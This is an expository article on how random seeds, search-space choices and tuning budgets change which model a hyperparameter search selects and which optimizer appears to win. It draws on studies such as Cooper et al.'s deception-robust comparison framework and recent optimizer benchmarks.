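# Arbitrariness in hyperparameter optimization: how search choices and random seeds change which model is selected

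## How a hyperparameter search picks a model, and where chance and choice enter

A machine learning model learns its parameters, the numbers inside it, from data. Its hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), the number of layers in a neural network, and the strength of a penalty that keeps the parameters small. Hyperparameter optimization is the process of choosing these settings, usually by training many candidate models with different settings, scoring each one on data not used in training, and keeping the one with the best score.

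A model's settings matter a good deal. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an automated search over the settings of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, raised its win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%. But the search also has settings that someone must choose, and chance affects it at several points. Two competent people who tune the same model on the same data can therefore end up with different models, and sometimes disagree about which method is better.

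### Training inside, search outside

Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a program that labels product reviews as positive or negative using logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word or phrase a weight and adds the weights up. The program has seven hyperparameters. Four control the classifier's input, including how long a phrase may be and whether very common words count. The other three set the type of penalty on large weights, its strength, and how precisely the program solves for the weights before it stops.

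A configuration assigns a value to each of the seven hyperparameters. The inner loop is training, which finds the weights that best fit the training reviews under a given configuration. The outer loop picks a configuration, runs the inner loop, records a score and then picks another configuration. A trial is one training run of one configuration, together with its score. The incumbent is the configuration with the best score so far.

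Weights and hyperparameters are picked in separate loops because a penalty always worsens the fit to the training data, and its benefit shows up only on new data. A program that chose both together to minimize training error would set the penalty to the smallest value allowed, whatever reviews it was trained on. The outer loop, which picks the hyperparameters, therefore needs examples that the inner loop never saw.

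For this reason, practitioners usually divide the data into three sets. The training set is used to fit the parameters, the validation set to score the configurations, and the test set to score the final model after the search is over. The test set is needed because a configuration can score well on the validation set by chance. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, illustrate this with a classifier that guesses at random between two equally common labels. Its hyperparameter has no effect, so its true error is 50% at every setting. Yet the lowest validation error found keeps falling as trials accumulate, because some sets of guesses happen to match more of the validation labels. When the selected classifier is scored on new data, its error returns to 50%.

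When they have little data, practitioners often use cross-validation instead of a single validation set. They split the data into, say, five parts, train five times with a different part left out each time, and average the five scores.

### Three ways to propose configurations

Before a search starts, someone has to define the search space by choosing which hyperparameters to tune and the ranges or distributions their values come from. In grid search, the user lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the program trains a model with every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, and four values for each of five hyperparameters already make 1,024.

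Random search draws configurations at random from the search space until the budget runs out. Each draw tries a new value of every hyperparameter, which helps when only one or two of them affect the score much.

Bayesian optimization uses the scores of the configurations already tried to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model to those scores that predicts, with little compute, the score of any untried configuration and the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then trains a model with a configuration whose predicted score is good or whose uncertainty is large, updates the statistical model with the result, and repeats.

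*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the number of training runs each search method needs in an example with five hyperparameters, five-fold cross-validation, and ten repetitions of the whole search on different portions of the data. The full grid takes 51,210 runs, random search 5,010, and Bayesian optimization 3,010. Most of the reduction comes from a decision to stop random search at 100 configurations and Bayesian optimization at 60, and the data don't determine either number.

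### The selected configuration as a noisy minimum

Let $E(\lambda)$ be the true error of configuration $\lambda$: its error on new data, averaged over everything random in training. Nobody observes it. A trial yields a validation error $\hat{E}(\lambda; s, D)$, which also depends on the training seed $s$ and on the split $D$ of the data into training and validation parts. The search settings $c$ (the search space, the grid spacing, the number of trials, the stopping rule) and a search seed $r$ together produce a list of candidates $L(c, r)$. The search returns the candidate with the lowest observed error:

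$$\hat{\lambda} = \arg\min_{\lambda \in L(c,\, r)} \hat{E}(\lambda; s, D)$$

Changing any symbol on the right other than $\lambda$ can change the result, even when the learning problem stays the same. In Bayesian optimization, the list of configurations also depends on the scores, because every score influences the next proposal. A lucky early trial can therefore determine which configurations the search tries.

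A random seed is a number that fixes the random draws in a run. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) lists what it typically controls in a neural network: the initial parameters, which examples go into each training step, and which units are temporarily switched off during training, a technique called dropout. In a random search, the search seed fixes which candidates are drawn, and some seeds leave parts of the search space untested. If a space of two hyperparameters is divided into quarters and four configurations are drawn at random, the chance that every quarter receives one is 3 in 32, or about 9%, by a formula from Franceschi and colleagues. With three hyperparameters, eight cells and eight draws, the chance falls to about a quarter of one percent. An evenly spaced grid of the same size always covers every cell.

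A randomized search can select a different model each time it runs. *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) treats the search's output, a configuration and the model trained with it, as a random variable. But Bischl and colleagues note that many search algorithms ignore the noise or assume that enough repeated splits will average it out.

### Random inputs and arbitrary ones

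Seeds and splits are random in the ordinary sense. A computer draws them from a known distribution and can draw again, so anyone with the computing time can measure how much they matter. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, distinguishes the variation between training runs that share a configuration, the variation that comes from the search procedure, and the variation that comes from how the data were sampled and split. The standard deviation of the score when one configuration trains again under different seeds is the seed noise. Search noise is the variation in the final result when the whole search runs again with a new search seed or slightly different settings. (How large each of these is in practice is a separate matter, and the measurements vary a lot.)

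The range of learning rates and the number of trials are not drawn from any such distribution. A researcher might search from 0.0001 to 0.1 because an earlier paper did, or stop at 100 trials because computing time ran out. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) call these inputs "hyper-hyperparameters" in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, and list them separately from the random seed in their formal definition of a search. They argue against modelling the choice as a random draw, because nobody samples search settings and it is unclear what distribution one would sample from.

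Grid search is the clearest case because it involves no random draws. If the training seeds and data are fixed, it returns the same winner every time, at least on software that repeats its calculations exactly, but moving the grid points may change the winner. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) regard the choice between powers of 2, powers of 10, and increments of 0.25 or 0.5 as arbitrary. They deliberately introduce randomness by perturbing the grid's ranges slightly, then repeat the search and count the resulting spread as another source of variance alongside the seeds.

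That works for small shifts around a range somebody already thought sensible. It doesn't cover larger choices, such as whether to tune a hyperparameter at all or leave it at the software's default. For those, the objection from Cooper and colleagues seems right. One can impose a distribution on such choices, but the distribution would be as arbitrary as the choice it replaced.

A choice can be arbitrary without being careless, since a researcher may have had a good reason for a search range and left that reason out of the paper, as Cooper and colleagues allow. Separating chance from choice matters mainly because the remedies differ. Averaging over more seeds reduces the effect of the seed, but it can't make up for a range that excludes the best learning rate.

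Researchers often fix the random seed for the sake of reproducibility. Of 85 computational linguistics papers that Bethard found through a keyword search, 24 used a single fixed seed. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat, though some software has given different results even then. The result still depends just as much on the seed, and another seed would have been equally justified. Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. This is sound advice for someone who wants one good trained model, but results from a tuned seed are poor evidence about learning rates, since there is no reason to expect a seed that was lucky with one configuration to be lucky with the next.

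### Configuration, model, conclusion

Running the search again with other seeds or settings may change the selected configuration. According to Google, two searches over the same space that differ only in the search seed typically end up with different hyperparameter values. This is often harmless. If two learning rates work equally well, it hardly matters which one the search selects.

The trained model can change even when the configuration does not. After a search, practitioners commonly retrain the winning configuration on the combined training and validation data, a step Bouthillier and colleagues include in the full procedure. This retraining also involves new random draws, so the model that ships is not the one whose score won the search. Unless a test set remains, there is no held-out data to validate it.

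In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a particular trained model (the artifact) from the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, each with different initial weights and a different order of training data. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the copies. It beat all 25 on one task and scored below all of them on another, perhaps partly because of small differences in the training setup. Researchers who write that BERT can do something usually mean the procedure, but the BERT that people download is a single artifact, which is weak evidence of what the procedure generally produces.

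Models with similar overall accuracy can also give different predictions for the same person. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, Cooper (2024) trained 100 random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, varying the seed and resampling the training data each time. All 100 models gave the same prediction for one defendant, but their predictions for another were split 50 to 50.

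A comparison between two methods rests on at least two searches, one for each method, so chance and arbitrary choices in either search can affect the result. Cooper and colleagues start from the observation that one search space can favour the first method and another can remove or reverse the advantage. A search long enough to find a strong model can also be too short to establish which algorithm is best. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a large study of algorithms that learn control policies, the ranking of algorithms on continuous-control tasks still shifted with the tuning budget after performance had begun to level off.

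### How often noise picks the worse of two

Concluding that A is better than B because A scored higher assumes that a second run of A would return the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which compares ways to fine-tune a language model, states that all its claims relied on this reasoning and that the assumption was never tested.

Say configuration A has a true accuracy of 90.2% and configuration B 90.0%, where true accuracy means the average over seeds. The seed noise is 0.3 points for both. Train each once and keep the higher scorer. If the noise is normal and independent between the two runs, the difference between their scores has mean 0.2 and standard deviation $0.3 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$. With $d$ for the true difference, $\sigma$ for the seed noise and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

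$$P(\text{better one wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.47) \approx 0.68$$

The search picks the worse configuration about 32% of the time. If it trains each configuration $n$ times and compares the averages, the noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and the quantity in the brackets becomes $d\sqrt{n}/(\sigma\sqrt{2})$. With five runs each, the error rate falls to about 15%. Getting it below 5% takes 13 runs each, or 26 in all. If the true difference were 0.1 points instead of 0.2, reaching the same error rate would take about four times as many runs.

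The calculation leaves out the error that comes from a finite validation set, so it understates that source of noise. However, it overstates the noise from seeds if both configurations use the same seeds and tend to do well or badly on the same ones.

Sharing seeds does not always help much, though. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compares rules for selecting configurations when the model must work on a different kind of data than it was trained on. Where a new rule and the standard rule picked different configurations, it ran both with the same five seeds. Which configuration did better depended on the seed in 10 of 12 cases for one new rule and in 11 of 14 for another. By comparison, in five independent pairs of runs, configurations A and B above would trade places at least once about 85% of the time, and two configurations with no true difference would do so about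 94% of the time.

How much a wrong pick matters depends on the purpose of the search. Choosing B lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, and under these assumptions it happens in about a third of single-run comparisons, so the average loss is roughly 0.06 points. Someone who only needs a working model can accept that loss, but a paper that relied on such a comparison would have about a one-in-three chance of wrongly reporting B as the better configuration.

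## Setting the search space, and how it can decide which method wins

Cooper and colleagues ran the same comparison of training algorithms twice, once with a narrow search and once with a wider one. The narrow search reproduced a well-known result from 2017, in which the simplest algorithm produced the most accurate image classifier. The wider search tuned one more hyperparameter of another algorithm, and the difference in accuracy disappeared.

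The algorithms are optimizers, the rules that use gradients to update a model's parameters. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the training error changes as each parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Heavy ball, or momentum, adds a fraction of the previous step. Adam also sets a separate step size for each parameter, with smaller steps where recent gradients have been large, which makes it an adaptive optimizer.

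Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, while the best adaptive optimizer, a relative of Adam called RMSProp, reached 9.60%. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the schedule for lowering it during training, which had affected performance most, and left the other settings at the software's defaults.

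One of those defaults was epsilon, a small number in the denominator of Adam's update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, and $v$ is a running average of its square. Epsilon prevents division by zero and is usually $10^{-8}$. But if epsilon is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, the denominator is about the same for every parameter, and the update becomes roughly $-(\alpha/\epsilon)\,m$, which is heavy ball with a learning rate proportional to $\alpha/\epsilon$.

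In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) drew a general rule from relationships like this one. An optimizer that can imitate another can never do worse than it if the search is thorough enough. If Adam loses to heavy ball, the search has probably missed the settings that make Adam behave like heavy ball. When they reran the 2017 code, they reproduced its result by tuning only the learning rate, but all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error once they also tuned momentum and epsilon.

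Adam with an epsilon of $10^{11}$ behaves almost exactly like heavy ball, so the wider search may have replaced Adam rather than improved it. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower claim about Adam with a small epsilon might have held up. However, Choi and colleagues also closed the gap by tuning only the learning-rate schedule. With their own range of schedules, every optimizer reached the same test error, within the error bars. The 2017 gap therefore seems to be due more to that study's search than to a property of adaptive optimizers.

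The error bars did not reflect this. Wilson and colleagues trained from five random starting points and found standard deviations of 0.14 points for SGD and 0.19 for RMSProp, against a gap of 1.95. But all five runs used the same default epsilon, and error bars of this kind measure seed noise within one search. More runs with that epsilon would have shown the same gap with less apparent uncertainty.

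### A demon that chooses the search settings

Cooper and colleagues wanted a way to draw conclusions that a different choice of search settings could not overturn. They call the whole process of running searches and drawing conclusions from them "epistemic hyperparameter optimization."

In their framework, a log is the complete record of one search: the code, the seed, the search settings, every score, and the time taken. A conclusion rule takes a set of logs and returns statements such as $p$, "SGD beats Adam". The usual rule is to compare the best score in each optimizer's log.

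They then imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, that wants to mislead someone about which algorithm is better. The demon picks the search settings and the seeds, runs as many searches as its time budget $t$ allows, deletes any logs it dislikes and hands over the rest. Every log it hands over is genuine, and it can't tamper with the random number generator. The demon is a worst case, so it also covers researchers who mislead unintentionally, through habit, accident or wishful thinking.

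The framework needs two symbols:

- $\Diamond_t\, p$ means that $p$ is possible within $t$. The demon has a strategy that is certain to bring $p$ about in the end and takes time $t$ or less on average. (It can rerun a search until it gets lucky, so the average time is what limits it.)
- $\mathcal{B}p$ means that the reader of the logs concludes $p$.

A procedure is safe from deception at budget $t$ if, for every statement $p$,

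$$\neg\,(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \;\wedge\; \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p)$$

A comparison passes this test if the demon can make the reader reach at most one of two conclusions, $p$ or its opposite. The CIFAR-10 comparison fails because one grid within the compute budget leads to the conclusion that SGD beats Adam, and another leads to the opposite.

Some reader always passes. Take an ordinary reader, whose conclusions are $\mathcal{B}_n$, and define a sceptical reader who concludes $p$ only if the ordinary reader does and the demon could not have led the ordinary reader to the opposite:

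$$\mathcal{B}_*p \;\equiv\; \mathcal{B}_n p \;\wedge\; \neg\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}_n \neg p$$

Suppose the demon could deceive this sceptic in both directions.

1. It can make the sceptic conclude $p$. By the definition, it can then reach a state from which it is unable to make the ordinary reader conclude $\neg p$. Since the demon can always delete its new logs and start over, work already done never takes an option away, so it was unable to do this from the beginning: $\neg\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}_n\neg p$.
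2. It can make the sceptic conclude $\neg p$. The sceptic concludes only what the ordinary reader also concludes, so the demon can make the ordinary reader conclude $\neg p$: $\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}_n\neg p$.

These contradict each other, so the sceptic is safe. But the definition is hard to apply in practice, because the sceptic has to know everything the demon could achieve in time $t$, and nobody can run every possible search to find out.

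### Defended random search

Cooper and colleagues give a practical version for random search. The researcher runs $K \times R$ trials, divides them into $R$ groups of $K$, and applies the ordinary rule to each group separately. The researcher concludes $p$ only if all $R$ groups agree.

The guarantee needs a limit on how much the search settings may vary. Suppose that any two sampling distributions a researcher might reasonably use never differ by more than a factor of $e^\gamma$ in the probability they give to any set of configurations. Then the procedure is safe from deception at budget $t$ if

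$$R \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{t\, e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

The argument behind the theorem bounds how often the demon can get a favourable group. A factor of $e^\gamma$ per draw becomes at most $e^{\gamma K}$ over $K$ independent draws, which limits how far the demon can push the odds by changing distributions. For at least one of the two conclusions, its chance of getting any one group to agree is at most $1/(1+e^{-\gamma K})$. It needs all $R$ groups to agree, and the chance of that is at most this bound raised to the power $R$.

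Suppose time is counted in trials, each group has $K = 10$ trials, and the demon has $t = 10{,}000$ trials. If $\gamma = 0.1$, so that reasonable distributions differ by about 10%, the formula gives 53 groups, or 530 trials. An honest researcher can then rule out deception by an adversary with almost twenty times the budget. The formula overestimates the number of trials needed, since 140 would be enough. The demon's chance per group is at most 73%, so with 14 groups it would need more than 11,000 trials on average.

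If $\gamma = 1$, the distributions may differ by a factor of 2.7, and the formula requires about 47,000 trials. The theorem is then no use, since running 10,001 trials would be enough to rule out a demon that can run only 10,000. With these values of $K$ and $t$, the formula improves on that trivial defence only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.69, which means that reasonable distributions differ by less than a factor of two.

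Smaller groups require fewer trials. With $K = 3$ and $\gamma = 1$, about 780 are enough. But each group then compares the best of only three random configurations, which is weak evidence of how the optimizers compare when properly tuned.

Researchers' ranges usually differ by far more than a factor of two. If one person samples learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 and another between 0.001 and 1, each gives some probability to values the other never tries. The ratio of the two probabilities is then infinite, and so is $\gamma$. The theorem therefore covers researchers who share a range but weight parts of it differently, not those who disagree about where the range should end. For example, a search with epsilon fixed at $10^{-8}$ has no overlap with one between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$.

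For their own experiment, Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule. They ran 200 random-search trials for each of SGD, heavy ball and Adam. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 11 sets of results at random from these trials, took a conclusion from each set, and recorded the majority conclusion. The sceptic accepts a conclusion only if a large enough share of the rounds supports it.

| Comparison | Rounds in which Adam lost | Rounds in which it did not | Conclusion at a 75% threshold | At 80% | At 90% |
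|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD against Adam | 21.3% | 78.8% | SGD is not better | None | None |
| Heavy ball against Adam | 16.8% | 83.2% | Heavy ball is not better | Heavy ball is not better | None |

The procedure does not support the 2017 conclusion at any threshold, and at the strictest threshold it supports no conclusion, which seems right for optimizers that perform about equally well. The percentages are not probabilities that a claim is true. All 10,000 rounds reuse the same 600 trials, so more rounds would add no evidence. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to majority voting. The researchers also chose epsilon's range after an exploratory search had shown where Adam did well, so the result still depends on a choice that the procedure does not test.

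### Whether the choice of range can count as random

Cooper and colleagues object to treating search settings as random draws, so they built their framework on logic instead of statistics. Bouthillier and colleagues' noisy grid search does treat small shifts in the grid as random draws.

In another experiment, Cooper and colleagues trained a small language model with heavy ball momentum and with Nesterov momentum, a close variant. Nesterov performed better when they tried learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but heavy ball did when they tried only 10, 20, 30 and 40. Both grids are reasonable, and randomly shifting the grid points would probably have shown how fragile the ranking was. Random shifts would not have helped in the CIFAR-10 case, because shifting a grid of learning rates doesn't change epsilon.

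For larger choices, such as whether to tune epsilon at all, it is more useful to know whether any defensible option reverses the result. But somebody still has to decide which settings the demon may use, and Cooper and colleagues leave that to what the research community accepts as reasonable.

### Multiverse analysis

Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, uses every defensible choice instead of only one. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each decision, runs the full analysis for every combination, and reports all the results.

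For a comparison of optimizers, the list might have two options for epsilon (default or tuned), two for the learning-rate schedule, three ranges for the learning rate and two rules for picking the winner. That makes 24 searches per optimizer, or 1,200 trials at 50 trials per search, though searches that differ only in how they pick the winner can share trials. If the same optimizer wins in all 24, the choice of search space did not decide the result. If the winner changes, the pattern of wins usually shows which decision is responsible.

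Choi and colleagues did something close to this without using the name. They took two tasks from an earlier benchmark that had tuned only the learning rate, and repeated the comparison with wider and wider search spaces. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam did worse than momentum on an image task, and plain SGD was slightly ahead of both on a language task. When they tuned every hyperparameter, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD on both tasks.

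*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) found a similar dependence on a single setting. NadamW, a variant of Adam with Nesterov momentum, was the fastest of its group overall when the search included the momentum hyperparameter. With that hyperparameter at its default, NadamW was about as fast as AdamW, the version of Adam it was meant to improve on.

The fraction of combinations in which one method wins, say 18 of 24, is not a probability, because anyone can raise it by adding near-copies of a favourable option. A multiverse also contains only the options somebody thought of. According to Choi and colleagues, papers on optimizers routinely left epsilon at its default, so a multiverse designed in 2017 might well have left it out too.

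The intended user also affects which options are defensible. Choi and colleagues set a separate search space for each optimizer and task, using early trials and their own experience. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) instead looks for optimizers that do well when the user has no prior knowledge of good values for the problem. An optimizer could easily do well under one approach and badly under the other without either result being wrong.

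### Baselines that nobody tuned

In a common and less subtle version of the problem, researchers tune their new method carefully but run the existing one with settings from an old paper. In language model pretraining, the existing method is usually AdamW. Many papers have reported that AdamW needs 1.4 to 2 times as much training data or as many steps as a new optimizer to reach the same loss (prediction error).

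In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Several earlier papers proposing new optimizers had taken their AdamW settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. On a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. That speedup is as large as most of those the earlier papers had claimed for their new optimizers.

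For a fairer comparison, Wen and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of each optimizer one at a time. They tried every value on a grid while holding the rest fixed, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing improved. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW tuned this way, and the speedup from the best alternatives fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

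Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have been fair either. The best weight decay, which controls how quickly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Small errors also mattered. For one pair of optimizers, doubling the better one's learning rate was enough to reduce its lead.

Tuning one hyperparameter at a time can miss good configurations, as the CIFAR-10 case shows. Raising epsilon from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{10}$ with the learning rate $\alpha$ held fixed would shrink Adam's steps to almost nothing. The loss would get worse and the procedure would reject the change, even though raising both together leads to a good configuration. Choi and colleagues avoided this by searching over epsilon and the ratio $\alpha/\epsilon$ instead of epsilon and $\alpha$.

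Two groups that both tuned carefully still disagree about which optimizer is better. Wen and colleagues found that Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole, clearly beat Mars, a variant of AdamW. Semenov and colleagues found the reverse in a benchmark they ran at about the same time. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text in each training step. Their batches held at least 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which suited their hardware, while the other group's most thoroughly tuned experiments used 100,000 or fewer. The other group's larger experiments also used lower learning rates, some carried over from smaller models. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one of the two groups, which calls it an initial investigation.

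Even the finding that Muon's advantage shrinks with model size turned out to depend on weight decay, which all the runs had used. In the follow-up *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's advantage over AdamW rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. The earlier measurement was accurate for Muon with weight decay, but it did not show that optimizers like Muon must lose their advantage as models grow.

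Giving each method the same number of trials helps but leaves other differences in place. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 configurations each for Muon and AdamW on four small tasks. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs when both optimizers saw the same amount of data. With equal training time, AdamW was ahead on both language tasks because their implementation of Muon took much longer per step. They also point out that equal numbers of candidates do not mean equal coverage of the search space. With only one randomly chosen candidate, the expected loss relative to the best candidate was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW.

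Unequal tuning matters less when it disadvantages the method that wins. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) ran Muon with learning rates that earlier researchers had chosen for AdamW, and presents its results as a lower bound on Muon's performance. This reasoning is sound because poorly matched learning rates can't explain a win for Muon, though they could easily explain a loss.

### Setting a range and knowing when to widen it

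A best value at the edge of a range is the clearest sign that the range is too narrow. If the highest learning rate in the grid performs best, a higher one might do better. Wilson and colleagues started with five learning rates, each a constant multiple of the last, and added more whenever the best one was at either end. If 2 was the best of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, they would try 4, and then 8 if 4 was better.

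Akhtar and colleagues budgeted for the same check. They began with 12 candidates, added six beyond the edges, and finished with five more at extreme values. The learning rates selected for Muon and AdamW were inside their ranges on every task. For a third optimizer, included as a control, the search still selected the lowest learning rate and the highest weight decay on all four tasks, so they advise caution about its results. When one method's best value is at an edge and the other's is not, the comparison probably understates the first method's performance.

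A search can miss a better region even when the best value it finds lies inside the tested range. In a 2017 search, the best learning rate for Adam on CIFAR-10 was 0.0003, and the grid included both lower and higher values. The search still missed a better region because checking the edges of a range only helps for hyperparameters that are varied, and epsilon was held fixed. Across four tasks, Choi and colleagues found best values of epsilon that spanned ten orders of magnitude.

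Tuning every setting takes too much compute, but a researcher can test whether an untuned setting could change the result. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) includes such a test. Its Muon runs use AdamW for some parameters, which requires a separate learning rate, and the researchers copied that rate from their tuned AdamW runs. On their 60-million-parameter models, they then varied it from half to 2.8 times the copied value. The best loss changed by at most 0.021, and the copied value was within 0.016 of the best. Muon's lead over AdamW was between 0.03 and 0.20. A better value could only have increased that lead, so copying the rate does not undermine the conclusion that Muon trains to a lower loss at that size.

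Very wide ranges also make a search less likely to try good values. Suppose the good learning rates for a model span half an order of magnitude, and a random search samples evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the range covers three orders of magnitude, ten trials have an 84% chance of including at least one good value. If it covers six, the chance is 58%. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* suggests that wide ranges are the likely reason two optimizers scored poorly in its tests. Their good hyperparameter values varied so much between tasks that the ranges had to be wide, and most of the extra space was bad.

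A two-stage search avoids much of this problem. Cooper and colleagues first ran one trial at each power of ten for epsilon, from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{12}$, and then moved the range towards the values that worked. They recommend a final range wide enough to include values where performance starts to get worse. Choi and colleagues also began with a broad search, used the results to set a narrower space for each optimizer, and checked that the best values were not at its edges. In many cases, fewer than 20 trials in the final space gave results similar to those from the full budget, not counting the trials used to find that space.

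## Measuring how much results vary between seeds and between searches

A search over a well-chosen space still gives a somewhat different result each time it runs. Before trusting a difference of 0.2 points between two configurations, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary by chance alone, which takes two experiments to measure.

To measure seed noise, the researcher trains one configuration several times on the same data split, with a new seed each time.

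To measure search noise, the researcher repeats the whole search. The winners' scores then differ partly because the searches picked different configurations and partly because each winner's training run had its own luck. To separate these, the researcher retrains every winner $r$ times and averages its scores. If $s_w$ is the standard deviation of those averages and $s$ is the seed noise, the part that comes from the search alone is

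$$\sigma_{\text{search}} \approx \sqrt{s_w^2 - \frac{s^2}{r}}$$

Suppose someone runs five searches and retrains each winner ten times with different seeds. Each winner's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 points across seeds, and the five winners' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard deviation due to the search is then about $\sqrt{0.25^2 - 0.30^2/10} \approx 0.23$ points. The scores should come from data the search did not use, because a winner's validation score is usually better than its score on new data.

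Another check, which takes less compute, is to enter the starting configuration in the search a second time. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) did this in *Beyond Model Capacity* while tuning a program that learns to trade Taiwanese shares. With five seeds per candidate, the winning configuration beat the starting one by 13.4 percentage points of validation return. A second set of five runs of the unchanged starting configuration beat the first set by 8.2 points. When they later trained both configurations with 100 seeds, the winner's median was 7.3 points higher, so it was better, but probably by less than it had appeared in the search.

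### How many runs a noise estimate needs

A standard deviation computed from a few runs is itself very uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation $\sigma$, given an estimate $s$ from $n$ runs, is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\leq\; \sigma \;\leq\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the $\chi^2$ terms are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. In multiples of the estimate, the interval is:

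| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 1.11 |

An estimate of 0.3 points from five runs is therefore compatible with a true seed noise from 0.18 to 0.86 points. The number of runs needed to tell two configurations apart grows with the square of the noise, so a plan based on those five runs could be wrong by a large factor. The upper end of the range requires 23 times as many runs as the lower end.

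The intervals are less reliable when scores are far from normally distributed. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, keeping the hyperparameters and data splits fixed within each experiment. They tested 122 of the resulting score distributions for normality. For image classifiers, 12 of 28 distributions departed from normality, mostly mildly. For time-series forecasting models, 59 of 94 did, many by a large amount.

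In one extreme case, the error of a small linear model forecasting the temperature of electrical transformers had a standard deviation of 0.0062 across seeds, but the best and worst seeds were 0.0608 apart, about ten times as much. One or two disastrous runs probably account for most of that standard deviation. If one seed in a hundred fails badly, a researcher who tries five seeds will miss the failure 95% of the time and conclude that the model is very stable.

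Borrowing a noise figure from a similar model is risky too. On CIFAR-10, Coakley and Gundersen measured a seed noise of 0.22 points for a 20-layer ResNet (a standard type of image classifier), 0.61 points for the 56-layer version and 0.17 points for the 110-layer version. A 101-layer ResNet trained on a small dataset of flower photographs had a seed noise of 1.78 points, with 9 points between its best and worst seeds. Seed noise also depends on training length. The 20-layer network's accuracy varied by 11 points across seeds after 10 passes through the training data, but by only 1.2 points after 200 passes. The noise measured in short trial runs can therefore be very different from the noise in full-length runs.

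### Variation that remains when every seed is fixed

Fixing all the seeds should make repeated runs identical, and on CPUs it often does. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, repeated one training run 50 times on CPUs with the same seeds and got the same result every time.

Graphics processors (GPUs), which most neural networks train on, are less predictable. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs even with the same seed. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can change the last digits of the sum.

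The differences start out tiny. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found a discrepancy of 0.003% in one test of a single operation. To see how much such discrepancies matter by the end of training, they gave each source of randomness its own seed, then varied one source at a time over 100 runs while they held the rest constant. GPU arithmetic has no seed, so they switched its deterministic mode on or off instead. These are the results for a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

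| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.23 |
| Order of the training data | 0.25 |
| Random changes to the training images | 0.23 |
| GPU arithmetic only | 0.22 |
| All of these | 0.26 |

Rounding differences alone produced about as much variation as completely different starting parameters. If the four sources of variation contributed independently, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.47, but the measured figure was 0.26.

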